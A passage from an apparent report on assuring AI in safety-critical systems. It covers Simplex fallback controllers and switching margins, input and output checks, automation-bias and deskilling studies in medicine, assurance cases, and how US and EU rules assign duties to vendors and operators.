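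In an invented example, an AI component sets the fan speeds for an operating theatre. The air pressure must stay at least 5 pascals above the pressure in the corridor, so that contaminated air doesn't drift in. It is normally 15 pascals above. The AI saves electricity by slowing the fans when it can, while the simple controller just runs them at full speed. If the AI slows the fans too much, the pressure falls by at most 0.5 pascals per second. The monitor reads the pressure every 4 seconds and takes 1 second to react. The fans then need 5 seconds to reach full speed, and the pressure may go on falling until they do. The monitor therefore has to switch at

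limit + fastest fall × total delay = 5 + 0.5 × (4 + 1 + 5) = 10 pascals.

In the worst case, the AI makes its mistake just after a reading slightly above 10:

| Time | Event | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The monitor takes a reading, and the AI then slows the fans | 10.1 |
| 4 seconds | The monitor takes its next reading | 8.1 |
| 5 seconds | The simple controller takes over | 7.6 |
| 10 seconds | The fans reach full speed | 5.1 |

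If the monitor waited for a reading below 5 pascals, the pressure could fall almost to zero. If it took a reading only every 14 seconds, it would have to switch at 15 pascals, the normal pressure. The theatre would still be safe, but the simple controller would be in control most of the time and the AI would save very little.

This calculation holds however the AI works, but it depends on the figure of 0.5 pascals per second, and the pressure may fall faster if someone props a door open. A sensor stuck at 12 pascals would make the monitor useless. Sha adds that faults in the unverified component must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller must always run on time. An AI program that can fill the memory of the monitor's computer does not meet these requirements.

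*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller does not have to match the advanced one. Sha's best-known example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the older control laws of the 747. Under the sophisticated controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second one can handle.

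### A test on a simulated microgrid

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied Simplex to a small simulated grid. A neural network controlled the voltage of a solar inverter, with a conventional controller as the backup. The voltage had to stay within 3% of 480 volts, so the upper limit was 494.4 volts.

The researchers described the recoverable region with a *barrier certificate*, a function h of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state. If h starts above zero and the conventional controller is in charge, a proof guarantees that it stays above zero. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor predicts what h will be at the end of the next step if it accepts the network's command. It switches if

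predicted h − largest possible prediction error ≤ 0,

or if the grid is too close to the edge of the range for which the error bound holds.

To test the switch, the researchers used a deliberately bad controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched at an average of 492.1 volts, about three steps (9 milliseconds) before the voltage would have passed the limit. Switching much earlier would have lost the network's speed advantage. In one grid layout, the network brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 for the conventional controller.

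They also searched for slightly altered inputs that would make the network break the limit, and found 19 across three layouts. The switch prevented a breach in all 19 cases.

The proof applies to a mathematical model of the grid. When Damare and colleagues compared that model with a more detailed simulator, the voltages differed by up to 1.4 volts in the most complex layout. That is more than half of the 2.3-volt margin in the switching test, which used a simpler layout. A real microgrid could differ from the model by more, so an operator would need to measure the difference and widen the margin.

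Switching back also needs a rule. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the simple controller stays in charge permanently in the traditional design, and they add a way to return control to a neural network. Damare and colleagues returned control only when the grid seemed likely to stay safe for several more steps. Without such a margin, the two controllers could alternate endlessly, as the energy saver and load balancer did over cell B.

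Some useful backup controllers are too complex to verify beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace that verification. This makes more backups usable, but the system then relies more heavily on the checks.

### Checks on inputs and outputs

For many AI components, nobody can specify a safe region. An operator can still check whether an input resembles the component's training data, whether the output is possible, and whether another method gives a similar result.

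A check for unfamiliar inputs has to consider them together. Suppose a forecasting model uses the day's temperature and the previous day's electricity demand, and in winter colder weather usually goes with higher demand. Let a be how much colder than average the day is, and b how far the previous day's demand was above average, both in standard deviations. If the correlation between them is ρ, a common measure of unfamiliarity is

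distance² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose the coldness of a day and the previous day's demand have a correlation of 0.9. If a day is two standard deviations colder than average and the previous day's demand was two standard deviations above average, the distance is 2.1, which is unremarkable. If the day is just as cold but the previous day's demand was two standard deviations below average, the distance is 8.9. Neither the cold nor the low demand is alarming alone, but the combination suggests a broken meter or a power cut. Engineers can apply the same measure to the numbers inside a neural network that reads images.

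The operator has to choose the distance at which the check raises an alarm. Luis and colleagues' check for unusual chest X-rays flagged about 9% of images, which gives an idea of the extra work but not of the share of unusual images it caught. To measure how many it missed, someone would have to look through all the unflagged images. An AI system can also be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one. The detector in Geneva, for example, missed many thin subdural bleeds, which are a well-known kind of bleed.

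Output checks are very effective for some tasks. Sha describes a fast sorting program that nobody can verify. A small proven program stops it from adding or removing items and then confirms that the list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, a slower proven program sorts it instead. The power-flow check on a dispatch plan is similar. But a range check can't catch the bleed detector's mistakes, since any score between 0 and 1 is possible for any scan.

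For a forecast, the operator can compare the AI with a simpler method. Suppose demand is 50,000 MW, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, and those of the simpler method have one of 2,000 MW. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the difference between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of about 2,240 MW. An alarm set at two or three times that figure would perform as follows:

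| Difference that raises an alarm | False alarms on ordinary days | Chance of catching a 7,500 MW error by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4,470 MW | 1 day in 22 | 93% |
| 6,710 MW | 1 day in 370 | 65% |

The alarm doesn't show which forecast is wrong, but the operator can respond by holding more power in reserve that day. Its weakness is that it assumes the two methods' errors are independent. If both methods were trained on the same ten mild winters, both may forecast far too little demand in a cold spell without setting off the alarm.

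### Why diagnosis has no simple safe state

The theatre's fans can run at full speed as a fallback. Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026), an opinion piece by a research director at the assurance company DNV, points out that autonomous ships can go to a safe state when an important function fails. A hospital has no similar safe state for a diagnosis, because the patient may be ill whether or not the AI gives an answer.

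Suppose a monitor withholds the bleed detector's score for 50 of 1,000 scans because they look unfamiliar. If 10% of those 50 patients are bleeding, as in the other patients, five people with bleeds lose the chance to be moved to the top of the list. The share may be higher, since a patient with a metal clip in the skull has probably had a serious problem there before. The hospital could move all 50 scans to the top, but 45 of them would show no bleed, which would double the detector's usual number of false alarms and delay other patients. Clinicians have to decide which option does less harm, since both harm some patients.

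A missing alert may also make the radiologist less careful. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study of ten NHS breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI had missed was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors. Still, a hospital should make sure that a scan whose score was withheld appears on the screen as "not assessed" and not as an ordinary unflagged scan.

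### Whether people catch the AI's errors

Because diagnosis has no automatic fallback, hospitals usually rely on a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers can measure how often this works.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

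| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion. If these rates held in a clinic, an inexperienced radiologist would correct about one in five AI errors, and a very experienced one would correct fewer than half.

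There are several reasons to doubt that these results would hold. Sánchez notes that the suggestions did not come from a real AI product, that their error rate, 12 in 40, is far higher than that of products in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The comparison is also between right and wrong suggestions, rather than between wrong suggestions and reading alone, so some of the gap may exist because right suggestions helped.

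Experience gave better protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 such ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

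Telling doctors about the problem may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received language-model advice containing deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Dratsch told RSNA, the North American radiology society, that automation bias can also decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions.

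### Whether people keep their skills

Falling back to manual work requires staff who can still do it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that began using AI to find polyps in late 2021, with the AI on or off depending on the date. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

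The study was not randomised, so some other change over those months may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so the growths the doctors missed may have been mainly less dangerous ones. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Chance could produce the same pattern, because an unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

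A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
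| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. The results contradict the Polish study less clearly than they seem to, because the trial's margin of error for experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which the Polish doctors may have become worse at finding.

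Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that they tested doctors after the AI had been taken away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The loss of skill may be temporary and disappear once doctors get used to working alone again. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills but not about fallback, because the staff who take over when an AI component fails will have been using it until then. The Polish study is closer to that situation.

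AI may help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with it performed better afterwards, though they studied only six doctors.

### Where people and AI do better together

The strongest evidence for human oversight comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez also reviews. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). In a randomised trial of colonoscopy with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI support, compared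 with 40.4% without it.

In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, by contrast, access to GPT-4 made little difference to 50 physicians' scores. Those who could use it scored a median of 76% on written cases, and those who could not scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily check a marked spot on an image, but checking a whole diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

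The good screening results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. If an AI system is usually right, radiologists who follow it will find more cancers on average, even if they rarely notice when it is wrong. MASAI therefore supports using AI in breast screening, but it does not show that radiologists catch the AI's errors. An operator who counts a person as a safety barrier needs evidence that the person can catch such errors.

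These studies all come from medicine, so their figures can't be applied directly to a control room. A grid operator who doubts a switching plan can run a power-flow calculation, while a radiologist has no such tool for a mammogram. But the operator may have only minutes to decide. Grid and telecom companies can test their own staff by putting faulty plans into simulator sessions and counting how many the staff reject. The faulty plans should be rare, because people who expect errors look harder for them.

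### What makes a fallback work

A manual mode that exists only in a procedure document may fail when it is needed, for example because there are too few staff to run it. If a screening service used AI to cut its reading work by 44% and reduced its staff to match, the remaining staff would have almost 80% more to read whenever the AI was off.

Staff also need practice working without AI, though this may not be enough. After the Polish centres introduced AI, nearly half of the colonoscopies in the study were still done without it, yet detection in those fell. A hospital should therefore schedule work without AI and measure how well staff do it. The equivalent in a control room is a regular shift or simulator session in which operators dispatch power stations or handle faults by hand.

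The operator should fix the threshold for switching off before there is a problem, because staff on a busy shift may be tempted to explain away a bad reading and carry on. Suppose the bleed detector normally flags 13.5% of scans and the hospital takes 100 scans a day. If the mix of patients stays the same, chance alone will produce 25 or more flags in a day only about once in two years. The hospital could therefore decide in advance to switch the detector off if it reaches 25 flags in a day, and keep it off until someone has investigated. It would need a separate rule for missed bleeds, because they do not raise the number of flags.

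One named person on every shift needs the authority to switch the component off without asking a manager or the vendor. That person must also be able to do this when other systems are down, something Rogers' engineers struggled with in 2022.

Finally, the operator has to rehearse the return to service, which can cause new problems, as the rush of reconnecting phones did at AT&T. The hospital has to decide what happens to scans taken while the bleed detector was off. If the detector scores only new scans when it restarts, a scan from an hour earlier that shows a bleed keeps its place in the queue while newer flagged scans go ahead of it. Staff can first run the detector silently on the waiting scans, compare its scores with the reports radiologists have already written, and then let it reorder the list again.

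## Who must show that the AI works, and with what evidence

A hospital may have run a silent trial, chosen a threshold and rehearsed its fallback without writing down why these steps together make the bleed detector safe to use. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power record that reasoning in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Few rules require an assurance case for AI. Existing rules put most duties on either the vendor or the operator, although each has evidence the other lacks.

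### An assurance case for the bleed detector

The hospital starts with the main claim that it is acceptably safe to let version 1.0 of the detector reorder the reading list. The context is adult head scans without contrast dye, in one emergency department where a radiologist reads every scan. The hospital also has to define "acceptably safe". Suppose it decides that scans of patients with bleeds must be read sooner on average than before, and that no scan may wait more than an hour.

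The argument connects the main claim to smaller ones. If the detector finds most bleeds, most patients with a bleed get an earlier reading. If a radiologist reads every other scan within an hour, a miss causes only a short delay. For each smaller claim, the table gives invented evidence and a doubt that would defeat the claim.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
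| Patients with bleeds gain most from an earlier reading | Doctors' review of last year's delayed scans | Patients with blocked arteries now wait longer and come to more harm |
| The detector finds at least 90% of bleeds here | A silent trial in which it caught 372 of 400 | The trial included unusually few thin subdural bleeds, which it often misses |
| It will go on doing so | Monthly re-reading of some unflagged scans | The sample is too small to reveal a fall to 80% |
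| It refuses scans outside its tested range | It refused all 60 test scans of children or with contrast dye | Nothing in the file tells it that a patient has a metal clip |
| Unflagged scans wait an hour at most | Waiting times from a two-month limited launch | The longest waits were all at night |
| The software does nothing else | Network records and failed attempts to delete a scan | The vendor's next update adds a connection |

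Suppose 14 of the 2,000 unflagged scans in the limited launch waited more than an hour, all of them between midnight and six, when only one radiologist was on duty. The fifth claim would then be false, even though the average wait was 25 minutes. The hospital could add a rule that moves any scan to the top of the queue after 45 minutes and then measure the waits again, or it could stop using the detector at night. Changing the claim to "most scans wait less than an hour" would be easier, but the argument would then fail, because it depends on every miss causing only a short delay.

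### AMLAS and the problem of favourable evidence

Researchers at the University of York published a method in 2021 for writing such cases about learned components. It is called AMLAS, for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, and it has six stages. Applied to the bleed detector, they would be:

1. *Scope*: describe the hazard, which is a bleed that nobody reads in time, and the detector's part in preventing it.
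2. *Safety requirements*: turn this into figures that someone can check, such as a sensitivity of 90% overall and a separate minimum for thin subdural bleeds.
3. *Data*: show that the training and test scans are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. *Learning*: record how the developers chose and trained the model, and why.
5. *Verification*: test the model against the requirements on scans that the developers did not use.
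6. *Deployment*: install the model in the wider system and check that it still meets the requirements there.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. If testers find in the fifth stage that the model misses too many thin bleeds, the developers may have to return to the third stage and collect more scans that show them. A hospital that buys a finished product can do the first, second and last stages and much of the fifth, but usually only the vendor has the records for the third and fourth.

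The main criticism of assurance cases is that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued this in 2011. A well-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A hospital that has already paid for a bleed detector could make the same mistake if it cites six months without complaints and never re-reads the scans the detector didn't flag.

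Haddon-Cave still wanted engineers to write such cases, but he recommended making them shorter and calling them "risk cases". The engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed that authors search for *defeaters*, doubts like those in the last column of the table, and record how they resolved each one. This brings the method closer to what Leveson wanted engineers to do, which was to look for ways a system could be unsafe.

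These replies answer only part of the criticism, because authors can choose doubts that are easy to answer, just as they can choose favourable evidence. A reviewer who does not report to the project's managers can reduce this risk, as long as the reviewer can add doubts and see the raw results. Little experimental evidence seems to exist on whether assurance cases, with or without defeaters, make systems safer. But a reviewer can find a missing step much more easily in a written case than in a folder of unconnected test reports.

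### Rules for hospitals and device makers

In England, NHS standards require the maker of health software and the organisation that deploys it each to produce a clinical safety case. US hospitals have no equivalent general duty, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the manufacturer. Most AI devices reach the market through *510(k) clearance*, which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance is evidence about a product and its intended use, so it does not show how well the product works at a particular hospital. Some software needs no FDA review, including certain tools that give clinicians recommendations they can check for themselves.

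Conteh and colleagues describe how US agencies share oversight of hospital AI. The FDA reviews devices before sale, while other bodies deal with records software, payment, privacy and deceptive claims. No single agency has authority over a product's whole life. The review identifies gaps in monitoring after sale, protection against bias, accountability, and hospitals' capacity to govern the AI they use.

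Under an FDA-authorised *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer can make certain updates without a new application. The plan describes in advance which changes the manufacturer may make, how it will test them and what their effects could be. For example, a plan might let the manufacturer retrain the bleed detector for newer scanners if its sensitivity on a fixed set of test scans stays at 90% or more. An update could meet this condition and still perform worse on one hospital's older scanner, so the hospital has to repeat its own tests.

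In September 2025 the FDA requested public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift. The request created no new duties. The same month, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) recommended that hospitals govern their AI tools, check them for risk and bias, monitor their quality and report safety problems confidentially. This guidance was voluntary when published. Many hospitals already do some of this, but far fewer do it for most of their models.

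### Rules for power grids and telecom networks

NERC's reliability standards bind the companies that own and run the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. They apply whatever technology a company uses, so they can cover an AI dispatch tool, but none appears to set a performance test specifically for AI. NERC's security standards require companies to record the configuration of important control systems, manage changes to them and deal with risks from suppliers. An engineer who installed a new version of the tool might therefore have to record the change and check that it had not weakened the system's security, but the security standards would not require a test of whether the new version recommends overloading a line.

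The operator must still keep the line within its limits, even if no rule covers the model. The solar plants that passed audits but tripped during faults show the weakness of relying on that duty alone. FERC now requires such plants to record disturbances. Regulators could require similar records for AI that affects dispatch, including the model's advice, the operator's action and the result. CISA and its partners warn that a reliable audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce even where regulations require one.

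Telecom rules are also mainly about security and outages. The FCC requires US carriers to report large outages. The UK's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires network providers to guard against security compromises, which it defines to include anything that affects a network's availability or performance. The EU's NIS2 directive requires telecom operators, energy companies and many healthcare providers to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents. None of these rules appears to require a specific test for conflicts between AI functions. A conflict that made download speeds swing every few seconds would probably be too small to report as an outage.

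### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its use, for example as a safety component in electricity supply or critical digital infrastructure. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the previous dates as August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

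Under the Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system (the *provider*) must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document its design and monitor it after sale. The organisation that uses the system (the *deployer*) must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs, and stop using it if it seems dangerous. A hospital can meet the deployer's duties without measuring the detector's sensitivity on its own patients.

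The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes systems that have no bearing on safety and are used solely for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or performance optimisation. But a system counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. The table shows how the definition might apply to some of the components discussed earlier, although regulators and courts may decide otherwise.

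| Component | Likely status | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed detector | High-risk, as a medical device | August 2028 |
| AI that protects power lines from overload | High-risk, as a safety component | December 2027 |
| Demand forecast used only to buy electricity | Probably not high-risk | Not applicable |
| Energy saver that shuts down mobile cells | Depends on what its failure can cause | December 2027, if high-risk |

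The energy saver is the hardest to classify. Its vendor sells it to improve efficiency, which suggests it is not a safety component, but if it shuts down a cell whose neighbour has no spare capacity, people may be unable to call an ambulance. That risk depends on the operator's network and the other functions running on it, which the vendor may know little about when it classifies the product.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are also exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore install a bleed detector in July 2028 and use it unchanged for years without the duties applying. A system can become less accurate even if its design stays the same, as happened with the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed.

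### The nine-agency guidance on operational technology

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from the US and six other countries published the most detailed advice available to infrastructure operators. They ask operators to understand AI's risks, decide whether they need it, set up ways to govern and test it, and prepare for its failure. The guidance is voluntary.

The agencies advise operators to first consider whether an established tool without AI would do the job. They give the example of a company that wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails. It aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and to improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. It also wants false alarms to be rare, but the example does not define "rare", so nobody could check that requirement. Meeting the downtime target in a single year would prove very little, because a company whose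 generators fail independently, four times a year on average, will see three or fewer failures in about 43% of years by chance.

The guidance recommends that operators test in stages, starting with simple tests on dedicated test equipment so that they can find and fix problems quickly. They should then run more realistic tests, including hardware-in-the-loop tests, on systems that are still separate from live operations. They should try the AI in production only after enough of this testing, and should treat production use as a further test. Operators can also ask the vendor how it tested the product and whether the results depend on a particular operating system or communication protocol.

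Besides a bill of materials, the agencies want vendors to disclose where they host a product's models and how they will use the operator's data. The agencies also advise operators to ask whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. A large utility may be able to insist on these terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

Operators should also decide in advance when to return to a system without AI, for example when outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. The guidance does not suggest any values, which is understandable because safe values for a water pump and a power line differ. However, this leaves operators to set the thresholds, which is the hardest part. The agencies add that staff should know how to bypass or replace the AI and be able to check its output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or data from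 a separate vibration sensor.

The agencies' strongest advice is against using language models for safety decisions, because these models can generate plausible but false information. The agencies suggest tools that explain an AI system's decisions, but consider it an open question whether these tools are good enough for operational technology.

The agencies also note that international standards for AI mostly cover office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial equipment. So an operator that follows all the advice still has no widely accepted test that its AI can pass.

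### Work on standards and monitoring

NIST is developing guidance that may help with this. In an April 2026 concept note, Sheh and Stanley propose a profile of NIST's voluntary AI risk framework for critical infrastructure. The profile would help operators choose ways to manage risk and state their requirements in terms that developers and suppliers can act on. Sheh and Stanley say it should address needs such as predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and rigorous testing. The note contains no tests or thresholds.

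RAND Europe and the UK's AI Security Institute are studying how a government can tell whether a whole sector is becoming fragile. They plan to track how much operators rely on AI, where weaknesses come from and how well operators have prepared for failures. The project draws on interviews, surveys and workshops, with detailed evidence from energy and water and further analysis of food and telecoms. It does not cover hospitals, and the project description contains no findings. The approach could still reveal risks that no single assurance case would show, such as many operators depending on the same vendor.

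In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment published on 3 December 2026, Pendleton and colleagues argue that governments and companies should act before AI becomes so deeply embedded that it is expensive to change. They draw a comparison with utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They add that AI needs electricity and telecom networks to run, so infrastructure and AI increasingly depend on each other. The comparison is a good reason to require fallbacks and records early, because both are hard to add later, but it does not show which tests regulators should require.

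### What vendors know and operators have to vouch for

The vendor of the bleed detector knows which scans it used for training, what changed in each version and what other customers have complained about. The hospital knows its patients, its scanners and how many radiologists work at night. A good assurance case needs both kinds of knowledge, but the hospital's managers, who have to answer for the detector's use, have only what the hospital knows and whatever the vendor tells them.

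If one hospital discovers that the detector misses most bleeds on scans from a certain machine and tells the vendor, another hospital with the same machine may not find out for months, or may have to discover the fault itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found at a 2024 workshop that infrastructure operators have established ways to share information about cyberattacks but nothing comparable for AI. It was also unclear what should count as an AI incident and which ones operators should report.

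The problem exists inside companies too. One workshop participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives pass to each other. If the chief information officer approves the model and the head of radiology uses it, each may believe the other has checked it.

In limited circumstances, the AI Act requires some vendors to share what they know about a system. If a company substantially modifies a high-risk system or turns another system into a high-risk one, it becomes the new provider. The original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A hospital that uses the bleed detector as sold is not a new provider, so it must rely mainly on the instructions and the contract. The contract can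 require the vendor to report failures found elsewhere, give notice of updates and let the hospital share its own test results.

### The case for stricter duties and the costs

The best argument for binding duties is that most owners of the solar plants knew about NERC's voluntary guidelines but did not follow them. Voluntary guidance on AI could fail the same way, because operators pay for the tests while patients and customers bear much of the harm from a failure.

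Testing also takes up radiologists' time. Checking 1,000 scans at five minutes each takes a radiologist about 83 hours. A hospital with ten such products would need more than 800 hours, or about 20 working weeks, and would have to repeat some of the work after updates. Delay can also harm patients if the product works, because an AI tool that gets bleeds read hours earlier can't help them until it is approved.

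The trade group MedTech Europe objects in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that medical devices remain subject to the AI Act while industrial AI is exempt. It wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through the existing device rules alone. Team-NB, the association of bodies that assess devices, says in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the decision does not change what developers must do, but that assessors may need a new authorisation. That could become a bottleneck, although the EU now lets assessors apply under both laws at once. The EU's postponement shows the risk of imposing duties before anyone has agreed how to test for them.

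Small operators would find strict duties hardest to meet. CSET reports that differences in resources strongly affect how well operators can manage AI risks, and recommends that operators share staff, expertise and the work of vetting products. If the law required every hospital to test its models alone, some small hospitals would give up useful tools, and others would report results from too few cases to be reliable.

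The case for making vendors disclose more is therefore stronger than the case for making every operator run a full trial of every tool. Vendors already have their test results, version histories and customer complaints, so sharing them takes relatively little work and helps all their customers at once. Operators would still have to test what the vendor cannot, such as the fallback and how the tool works with other automation, and test more where a failure could do more harm. Small operators could pool their cases for the remaining tests. But if vendors only had to disclose the faults they knew about, they would have a reason not to look for more, so they would also have to be required to monitor their products in use.
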